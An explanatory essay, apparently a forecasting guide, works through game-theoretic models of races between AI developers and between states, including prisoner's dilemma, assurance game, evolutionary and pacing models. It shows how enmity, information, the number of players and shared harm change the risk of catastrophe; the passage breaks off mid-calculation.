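Risk rises with enmity because the more a developer minds losing, the larger the chance of catastrophe it will accept to avoid losing. With no information, enmity (*e*) and the number of developers (*n*) appear only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues show that a windfall clause, a pledge to give away much of the winnings, also lowers it.

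A larger µ always reduces risk, because cutting safety then gives a developer less of an advantage. Policymakers have little control over µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they could steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

### More developers

Adding developers makes the race more dangerous, for reasons that depend on what the developers know. With no information, each developer is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness and has less reason to be careful. With public information, the leader chooses its safety level by the same rule however many developers there are, but the runner-up tends to be closer. When µ is 2, the average gap between leader and runner-up falls from 0.67 with two developers to 0.33 with five.

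Adding developers also mostly increases risk in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's race model, each developer may devote a smaller share of its compute to research as others enter, but the industry's total risk still rises in the cases he calibrates because each additional developer brings its own hazard. In the 2013 model, an extra developer adds risk only by changing who wins and how careful the winner is.

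That second channel is why more developers can sometimes make the race safer under private information. Take *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5. With two developers, *d* is 1.5, so a developer takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, which happens 30 percent of the time. The winner is the more capable developer, so it takes risks only if both do, which has a probability of 0.3², or 9 percent. With five developers, *d* is 3, so each takes risks 60 percent of the time, but the probability that all five do is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. A winner that takes risks also tends to have a capability closer to *d*, and so to take smaller risks, because it is the best of five. Its average chance of causing a catastrophe is one in six, compared with one in three with two developers. The overall risk falls from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

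If the same developers knew one another's capabilities, increasing their number from two to five would raise the risk from 10 to 22 percent, so the exception is not an argument for breaking up large developers. Armstrong and colleagues think dividing developers would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new ones could somehow forget what they knew about each other. They recommend encouraging mergers instead.

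The model also takes the number of developers as given. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, firms keep racing if there are enough of them, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

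### Why knowing more can hurt

The best-known result of the 2013 paper is that information can make a race more dangerous. In the model, developers are always safest when they know nothing. A developer that doesn't know its position has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including those in which it would win easily and cutting safety would only add risk. Once it knows more, it can cut safety where doing so helps it most.

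What it learns determines when it cuts:

- **With private information**, weak developers take the most risk. They seldom win, so they seldom pay for their own carelessness. A careless developer wins only when all its rivals are weak as well.
- **With public information**, close contests are the dangerous ones. Two strong developers can push each other to very low safety if they know that they are nearly equal.

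When µ is large, all developers are weak much less often than the top two are close. With two developers and *e* at 0.5, raising µ from 5 to 10 cuts the risk to a quarter under private information, from 3.0 to 0.75 percent, but only to half under public information, from about 10 to 5 percent.

Public information can instead be safer than private information when µ and *e* are low. With two developers and both values at 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. Under the model's formulas, public information is safer than private for any number of developers whenever *e* is below 1 and µ is no larger than *e*. For two developers with *e* at 0.5, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.7.

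Private information makes the race riskier here because weak developers stay careless even when they hardly mind losing. With µ still at 0.5 and *e* lowered to 0.1, the risk drops to 19 percent with public information, because a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose total safety and everyone knows it is ahead. With private information the risk is still 70 percent. Each developer's safety is its capability divided by 1.1, so the scores are all within 0.05 of each other. A developer that was even slightly more careful would lose to a much weaker and less careful rival.

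These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by making a developer's chance of winning rise smoothly with its lead. They call the steepness of this rise decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is 6 in a two-player race, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. When *m* is 50, the same lead gives a chance of more than 99 percent. As *m* grows without bound, their model approaches the 2013 model.

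Risk is usually lower when luck matters more, because a cut in safety is less likely to change the outcome. As luck increases, risk falls faster under public information, where the dangerous cases are close contests and a little luck greatly reduces the benefit of cutting safety. With µ at 1.44 and *e* at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Even without luck, the difference is small at these values, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent for both.

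Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with military history. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. They argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. In the Space Race, by contrast, the Americans hurried because the public launch of Sputnik revealed that their rival was close. These examples fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the comparison includes only one case for each combination of information and gap between rivals, and missile counts measure a country's speed rather than its care.

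In 2026, what AI developers know about each other falls between the model's private-information and public-information cases. Benchmarks show roughly how good their released models are, but their internal models stay hidden. A forecaster can't rely on the 2013 paper's headline result to judge whether more disclosure would reduce risk, because that result depends on *e*, µ and luck. Some dynamic models also suggest the opposite, because in them hidden capability makes restraint harder to sustain.

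### Holding safety fixed when three developers enter

The no-information case illustrates the error in a single-actor forecast. When *e* and µ are both 1, two developers each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Suppose a forecaster has measured this safety level correctly and then learns that three more developers are about to enter the race.

If the forecaster keeps safety at 0.5, the forecast risk stays at 50 percent, because the five developers are equally careful and it doesn't matter which one wins. In the model, however, safety falls to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent.

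If five developers all choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins a fifth of the time, and each one's best response to the others is to drop to about 0.35. If they all do so, the best response becomes 0.275, then about 0.24, and so on towards 0.2. A forecaster who allows for only one round of reactions would predict that the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 65 percent, which is half of the full increase to 80 percent.

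Forecasters often hold a rule fixed instead of a number, and in the other two cases this leads to a less obvious error. For example, someone who has studied two developers under private information might conclude that developers choose safety equal to half their capability, and then apply this rule to five developers.

| Percent, *e* = 1 and µ = 1 | Two developers | Five, same rule as before | Five, new equilibrium |
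|---|---|---|---|
| No information (rule: *s* = 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Private information (rule: *s* = *x*/2) | 67 | 58 | 83 |
| Public information (rule: *s* = Δ) | 67 | 83 | 83 |

Under private information, the fixed rule predicts that risk will fall when the number of developers rises from two to five. The strongest of five developers is usually more capable than the strongest of two, so the winner would be safer under that rule. In equilibrium, however, each of the five developers sets its safety level at a fifth of its capability instead of half, and risk rises. This is an example of the Lucas critique, because the fraction changes with the number of developers and is not a fixed measure of how careful they are.

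Under public information, the fixed rule gives the right answer because it describes how the leader reacts to the runner-up, which doesn't change when more developers join. A forecaster who held the leader's average safety at its old level of one third would still wrongly predict a 67 percent chance of disaster.

In some races the error disappears. If µ is 5 or more and *e* is 1, both two and five developers choose total safety when they have no information, so the entry of three more does not change the level of safety. It therefore helps to ask, before building a race model, how much, if anything, a developer could gain by cutting corners. However, neither µ nor *e* has a natural unit, so forecasters should not apply the 80 percent to actual companies.

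### What the model leaves out

**Developers choose once, at the same time.** Fudenberg and Koh place the model among static games with "once-and-for-all decisions". In the model, a developer can't slow down after a worrying test result or respond when a rival cuts its precautions. This probably matters most near the end of the race, when managers may come to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe and spend far more on safety than they had planned. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe gradual cuts in precautions only to illustrate how developers might reach equilibrium, and their equations contain no such steps.

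The model assumes that safety work always slows development. There is good reason to think that some of it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. But the policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that safety and capability might support each other, in a 2015 online reading group discussion, *Superintelligence 28*, of the race model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe in order to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for probing assumptions.

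A forecaster can partly answer this objection by counting only costly precautions in *s*, since developers would take the profitable ones whatever their rivals did. The model then covers less of what people call safety, and a low *s* no longer means that a developer is careless in general.

**The model assumes that everyone has the same enmity towards everyone else.** In reality, an American developer may mind losing to a Chinese state project much more than losing to another American company. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly point out that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. With two developers and public information, the leader has to keep the runner-up from undercutting it, so by the earlier derivation its safety is Δ divided by the runner-up's enmity. Even a leader that wouldn't much mind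 losing must therefore cut its precautions if the runner-up would mind.

**The model assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe.** In practice, developers test dangerous systems during the race, so one that never wins can still have an accident. The American satellite programme, for instance, had a failed launch in December 1957 before it succeeded. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the outcome. In a race between two developers with no information, with *e* at 1, µ at 2 and the highest score always winning, both choose total safety if only the winner's safety counts. If each developer's safety counts for half, both choose 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe rises from zero to 50 percent. Each chooses less safety because a precaution still lowers its score by the full amount but now affects only half the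 risk.

**The model predicts who finishes first, but not when.** Adding the same amount to every developer's capability should bring the technology closer, but in the model it changes no choice or risk, because only differences in score, which depends on capability and safety, matter. A race with an 80 percent probability of catastrophe could therefore end in 2028 or 2048. The formula from the first section converts the 80 percent into a cumulative hazard of about 1.6, but the model gives no way to spread this hazard over time. It also can't show whether racing shortens the takeoff period, or how many months of extra safety research a slower race would allow.

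## Choosing the players, their goals and who bears the harm

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every developer wants to win and gets nothing if there is a catastrophe. Other race models assume that the players are governments, or that an accident hurts only the careless developer. These assumptions often determine whether a model predicts a race at all, so a forecaster needs to justify them.

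### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one, at which it makes less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and gets the larger payoff. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm.

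Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, so at baseline each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone comes first 75 percent of the time. It expects 8 minus the harm, and its rival expects 4 minus the harm. If the harm is 1, the payoffs are these, with country 1's first in each cell:

| Harm of 1 | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
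|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays at baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Country 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating if its rival stays at baseline, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5. A promise to stay at baseline doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

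Now raise the harm to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| Harm of 3 | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays at baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries stay at baseline and one where both accelerate. Neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

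The switch happens when the harm equals the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the gap between first and second place. Here that is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

### Who bears the harm

In the RAND game, both countries suffer the full harm once either one accelerates. If the other then accelerates too, it adds no harm, so a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating as well, however terrible the harm is.

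Suppose instead that a harm of 3 falls only on a country that accelerates. Against an accelerating rival, a country gets 4 by staying at baseline and 3 by accelerating. Staying at baseline is best whatever the rival does, so there is no race. The same happens if everyone suffers but two accelerating countries cause twice the harm of one, because staying at baseline against an accelerating rival then gives 1 and accelerating gives 0. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

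Assuming that only the developer is harmed is reasonable for a faulty product that drives customers away, but poor for losing control of a very powerful system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares loss of control with two dangers familiar from older arms races, being overtaken and starting a war. Unlike being overtaken, loss of control also harms the country that finishes first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks of this kind to a race between countries could create conditions for cooperation.

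### Companies or states, two or many

Abraham and colleagues treat countries as the players and assume that governments steer their companies. Governments can restrict chip exports and redirect national spending, and they have the most to gain from a military advantage. But companies currently decide how quickly to train and release most frontier models. A government isn't really a single player either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that the party in power in the United States is also playing a game against the other party, with a presidential election every four years.

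The choice of players affects which remedies a model can include. A government can fine a company that cuts corners, which changes the payoffs for every company in the country. No authority can do this to two rival states, so they depend on verification and threats. The players should usually be companies in a forecast about a national safety rule and states in a forecast about a treaty.

A two-player model suits a contest between the United States and China, since few other countries have the computing power and talent to compete. For the five main US developers, it makes restraint look too easy. Suppose one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each of a developer's four rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single rival.

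### What the players want

A company that maximises profit can't lose more than it is worth. Bankruptcy and human extinction both leave its shareholders with nothing, so a model of such companies should put the payoff from catastrophe near zero. A government that puts its country's survival first has much more to lose, so its payoff from catastrophe should be far below zero. The people in charge may also have private goals. A reader of the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that superintelligence could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost forever.

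Sincere concern for everyone can lead a player either to hold back or to race, so a forecaster can't assume it leads to restraint. In the RAND example, a country that valued its rival's payoff as much as its own would never gain by accelerating, because the two prizes always add up to 12 and acceleration only adds harm. (Enmity in the 2013 model measures roughly how far a developer is from this attitude.) But a player may also race out of concern for everyone if it believes the world will be better off if it wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries winning the race.

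### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build AGI: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will be.

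Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be extremely unstable under these conditions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so each country would be tempted to break out of the deal and would fear that the other was about to. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a bad analogy, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. A country that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds a well-behaved one and turns it on. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

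Supporters of racing can also argue that slowing down adds little safety. Safety researchers learn most from the newest systems and may need AI's help to make later ones safe, so a slower race could also slow their work. If so, acceleration adds little harm while the gap between first and second place is enormous, and the first of the two tables applies.

Ash's 50 percent figure doesn't follow, however. In the blog post's model, mutual restraint is worth 0, a safe win is worth 1 and catastrophe costs *D*. A country that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, so it expects (1 − *p*) − *pD*. It does better to hold back, provided its rival does too, when

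*p* > 1/(1 + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

The fear of losing still affects how the game is played. With *D* = 9 and *p* = 20 percent, it is an assurance game. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71 percent sure. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, but it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

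### The case for an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a race risks a war between great powers, loss of control of the system and damage to liberal democracy. The danger of racing grows with the power of the technology.

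Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument in three steps, starting with payoffs that match the pro-racing view and then revising them. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, not their exact values.

| Payoff to one country | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
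| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision accounts for five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving technical alignment would directly remove only the first kind. The others also need laws, treaties and social changes, which take longer than a race allows.

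For the second revision, they argue that a decisive advantage may require a long lead, which rivals can shorten by stealing the trained model or sabotaging data centres. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers.

The third revision, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, affects the result most. In the row before it, racing and restraint both give a country 3 if its rival restrains itself, but racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0 if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. With the higher payoff, restraint is worthwhile if the rival is at least one-third likely to restrain itself too, but this increase assumes that cooperation or deterrence will deliver large benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete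 proposals for enforcing an agreement, and that deterrence could lead to military escalation.

Extending the first revision to a country that races alone would produce the same game more directly. That country can also lose control of its system or provoke a preventive war. If those risks lower its payoff below 3, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium without any extra benefit from cooperation.

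Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### Careless developers that others imitate

Both arguments assume that players work out their best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whoever is earning more. The model tracks which behaviour spreads through a population of developers, set at 100 in the simulations.

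Developers compete in races of *W* rounds. A SAFE developer pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer skips the cost and moves at speed *s*, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. Developers also earn smaller profits during the race. An UNSAFE developer loses everything in a disaster with probability *p*.

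In a short race, the prize is so large compared with the profits and costs of each round that only the prize matters. If one unit is what each of two SAFE developers earns per round by sharing the prize, the payoffs are:

| Payoff to the developer in the row | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

An UNSAFE developer that beats a SAFE one takes the whole prize and takes it sooner, so its payoff includes the factors 2 and *s*. Developers as a group earn more when all are SAFE if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But SAFE spreads only if it earns more on average against an even mix of both types, which requires 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

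When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, UNSAFE conduct spreads and developers earn more from it than they would from SAFE conduct. Above 78 percent, SAFE conduct spreads. Between the thresholds, UNSAFE conduct spreads even though developers would all earn more if they were all SAFE. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this middle range.

In this middle zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a disaster risk of 67 percent and an assurance game from 67 to 78 percent. UNSAFE conduct still spreads in the assurance game, because a SAFE developer gets nothing when it meets an UNSAFE one. Forecasters therefore can't predict restraint just by showing that AI development is an assurance game.

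With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, since a single UNSAFE developer can take the prize from all the SAFE ones. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent. Adding developers that start SAFE and then copy their rival's last move changes neither threshold in a short race.

In a very long race, each round's profits and the chance of getting caught matter more than the prize. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, safety costs 1, and inspectors catch an UNSAFE developer half the time, which costs it that round's sales. Two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round, while two UNSAFE ones earn 1.2 each if the risk of disaster is 20 percent. SAFE conduct spreads anyway, because a SAFE developer gets the whole market when its rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But their measure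 of welfare covers only what developers earn, so this advice shouldn't extend to accidents that hurt the public.

They also tried making disasters hurt the SAFE rival. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a SAFE developer that is losing to an UNSAFE one has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, shared harm helps UNSAFE conduct spread, because developers copy whoever earns more and a disaster that hurts both reduces the SAFE developer's advantage. By their formulas, without inspections, the disaster risk needed for developers that are always SAFE to win out rises from 64 to 74 percent.

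Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, dropped the assumption that every developer competes equally with every other. Arranging developers on a grid, where each has the same number of competitors, hardly changed how common unsafe conduct was. It became much less common in networks where a few developers compete with very many others and most with only a few. Regulators might then influence a whole industry through a handful of well-connected companies.

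Evolutionary models suit repeated races for ordinary AI products, where managers can see which companies prospered and copy them. They are a poor fit for a single race to superintelligence, because there would be no earlier catastrophes for anyone to learn from.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two self-interested governments would both pause work on superintelligence. Each chooses once, at the same time as the other. The safety level is 1 for a government that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing government wins, there is therefore a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

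The leader is ahead by a margin Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology, which in the equations works like luck. If both governments make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This is a logistic contest, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead. With Δ and σ both at 0.1, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both developers pause. If only the leader races, it adds the 0.15 it saves on safety to its margin, and its chance rises to 92 percent. If only the leader pauses, it falls behind by 0.05 and its chance drops to 38 percent.

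A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, where the winner takes all, losing is worth 0. Catastrophe costs each government *C*. When *C* is 3, the formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| *C* = 3 | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Leader races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

This is an assurance game in which the follower needs much more reassurance than the leader. The leader should pause if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will. The follower gains so little from joining a pause, 0.27 instead of 0.25, that it should pause only if it is at least about 86 percent sure that the leader will. A negotiator who assumed that both sides needed the same reassurance would put too much effort into reassuring the leader.

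Self-interest supports a moratorium once *C* is high enough:

- Below about 2.8, the follower would race even if the leader paused, so both race.
- From 2.8 to 4.3, both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is to pause too.

If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two limits fall to about 1.7 and 2.7. If losing safely is still worth 0 but σ doubles to 0.2, the limits fall to 1.2 and 1.4, again because more luck makes cutting safety less useful.

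A bigger lead can also let the less safe developer win. Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States build a healthy lead so that it could spend part of that lead on safety. With Δ at 0.2 and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader in the model does this, and the follower races to catch up. The follower then has a 38 percent chance of winning with the less safe system, an outcome the paper calls "subversion".

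The paper's moratorium is also milder than a real one, which would give neither government the technology while it lasted. When both governments pause in the model, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, and 73 percent of the time it is the leader. If mutual pausing were worth 0 to both, as in the blog post, each would race against a paused rival unless *C* exceeded about 5.7. The blog post's formula gives the same figure for a 15 percent risk.

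The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, open letters, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. This evidence shows that worry has spread, but not whether either government puts *C* above 2.8. Some of the polls were about the likelihood of a catastrophe, which the model fixes at 15 percent, and not how bad it would be compared with losing.

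### Telling which game a real case resembles

A forecaster can classify a real contest by asking whether each player would still race if it knew its rival had stopped, and whether it would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing.

| | Would race against a racing rival | Would hold back against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Would hold back if the rival did | Assurance game | Harmony: no race |
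| Would race if the rival held back | Prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock | Chicken |

In a deadlock, both players prefer a race to mutual restraint, perhaps because they think the danger is tiny and the benefits are urgent. In chicken, each player wants to race alone but would hold back to avoid a race between the two. The players can also rank these outcomes differently from each other, as the leader and follower do under subversion.

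Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so seeing two developers race doesn't show which game they are in. A chief executive's statement that "we have to race because they are" is also consistent with both. A developer's response when a rival visibly slowed down, or the reasons it gives for speed, is more useful evidence. A developer that mainly wants earlier medical cures or revenue would have reason to move fast even without a rival.

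When there is no such evidence, a forecaster can estimate the quantities that determine which game the players are in: how much speed a player gains by cutting precautions, how much more first place is worth than second, how much risk a lone racer creates, and how much risk a second racer adds. If plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold between two games, the forecast should include both. The games call for different policies. Verification can be enough in an assurance game, because neither side wants to cheat once it trusts the other. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

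Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have begun a race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little sign in China's public words or actions that it is trying to get there first. The US government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country bent on winning would be unlikely to do. These observations are evidence against assuming that a rival is certain to race. They are weaker evidence about the payoffs, because Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and governments may behave quite differently once they take it seriously.

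## Modelling how developers respond to each other over time

In most of the games discussed so far, each player makes one choice and cannot change it. Real developers watch each other's releases and revise their plans every few months. When a forecaster models this, the same assumptions about money and danger can lead to either a race or mutual restraint, and the outcome can depend on how quickly each developer learns what the other is doing.

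### Leaders and laggards in patent races

Economists first modelled races of this kind for patents, where the first inventor takes most of the gain. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that each pay a constant cost while they do research. The more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to make the discovery in the next month. The patent is worth enough to pay for one firm's research, but not for both firms to continue until one succeeds.

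Under these conditions, a firm that starts even one day before its rival ends up competing alone. If both stayed in, the earlier firm would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. It would never quit after that, so the later firm would expect a loss. The later firm foresees this and drops out at the start because it can never become the more likely winner, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

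Fudenberg and colleagues find two ways to keep the follower in the race. If research has two stages, the follower can get lucky in the first and jump ahead. If firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, the race again has only one firm.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck and each competitor responds to the other's progress. In its main model, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, so it tends to pull away, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. The leader therefore works harder when the follower catches up, while the follower eases off when the leader moves further ahead. In the budget example from the first section, *b* would be positive for the leader and negative for the follower.

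*Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory experiment with nearly the same title, gave their theory only limited support. Tied competitors did invest more near the end of the race. But leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap widened.

A small lead in AI also may not make rivals drop out. A developer that comes second can still sell its models, and it can overtake the leader by buying more compute or copying a method. The patent models also leave out any shared danger, since a firm in them can lose money or the race, but its rival's research can't destroy it.

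### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh add that danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They published the paper in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier.

Two developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one time unit at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A developer races by going at speed 1, and paces by keeping its capability level with the threshold, which requires speed *g*.

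Neither developer faces any hazard of a catastrophe while both are at or below the safety threshold. Once the leader's capability is above it, both face the same hazard of a catastrophe that permanently ends their profits. This hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the safety threshold catches up with the leader's capability.

Before any catastrophe, a developer's profit is

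e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

When *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a developer's profit rises by 22 percent if it gains 0.1 units of capability and falls by about 10 percent if its rival does. If both gain 0.1 units and nothing goes wrong, both profits rise by about 11 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two rules. Under the racing rule, both developers always go at full speed. Under the pacing rule, developers that are level with each other and with the safety threshold keep to speed *g*. A developer that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader either waits for it or races on, whichever benefits the leader more. A rule counts as an equilibrium only if neither developer would gain by departing from it in any position, even when one is far ahead.

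If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, the two cutoffs come from comparing what a developer loses by slowing down with the hazard it avoids.

If both developers slow down together from 1 to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth because its own capability grows more slowly, but regains (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival's does too. The net cost to each is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than this, both prefer pacing to racing.

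A leader that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α* and gets nothing in return from its rival. If it is at the threshold, though, it still avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If *λ* is larger than (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down at the threshold is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down, so the racing rule is no longer an equilibrium.

When *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

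| Hazard above the threshold | Racing rule | Pacing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, which is how much a developer gains when its rival slows down. Fiercer rivalry (a larger *β*) makes pacing easier to sustain because each developer has more to gain from the other's restraint. If *β* rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

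Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since pacing then gives up less growth. At a hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.56 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.88, so only pacing remains of the two equilibria. A forecaster who counts only the direct effect of safety research on accidents would miss this effect on behaviour.

The hazard can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold, instead of staying constant. Fudenberg and Koh then calculate the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, which they call the effective hazard, and compare it with the same cutoffs. More patient developers are also more inclined to pace in this case, because they give more weight to the dangerous later part of the race.

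The table covers behaviour that depends only on the developers' current positions. Developers could also reward or punish each other for earlier actions. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that developers race in every equilibrium then requires them to be impatient, in addition to a low hazard. With these values of *α* and *β*, the discount rate would have to be above 4.5 for the proof to apply.

### The same parameters, two outcomes

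Now set the discount rate at 3 and the hazard at 0.9, in the middle region. For each dollar of current profit flow, two developers that are level with each other and with safety get

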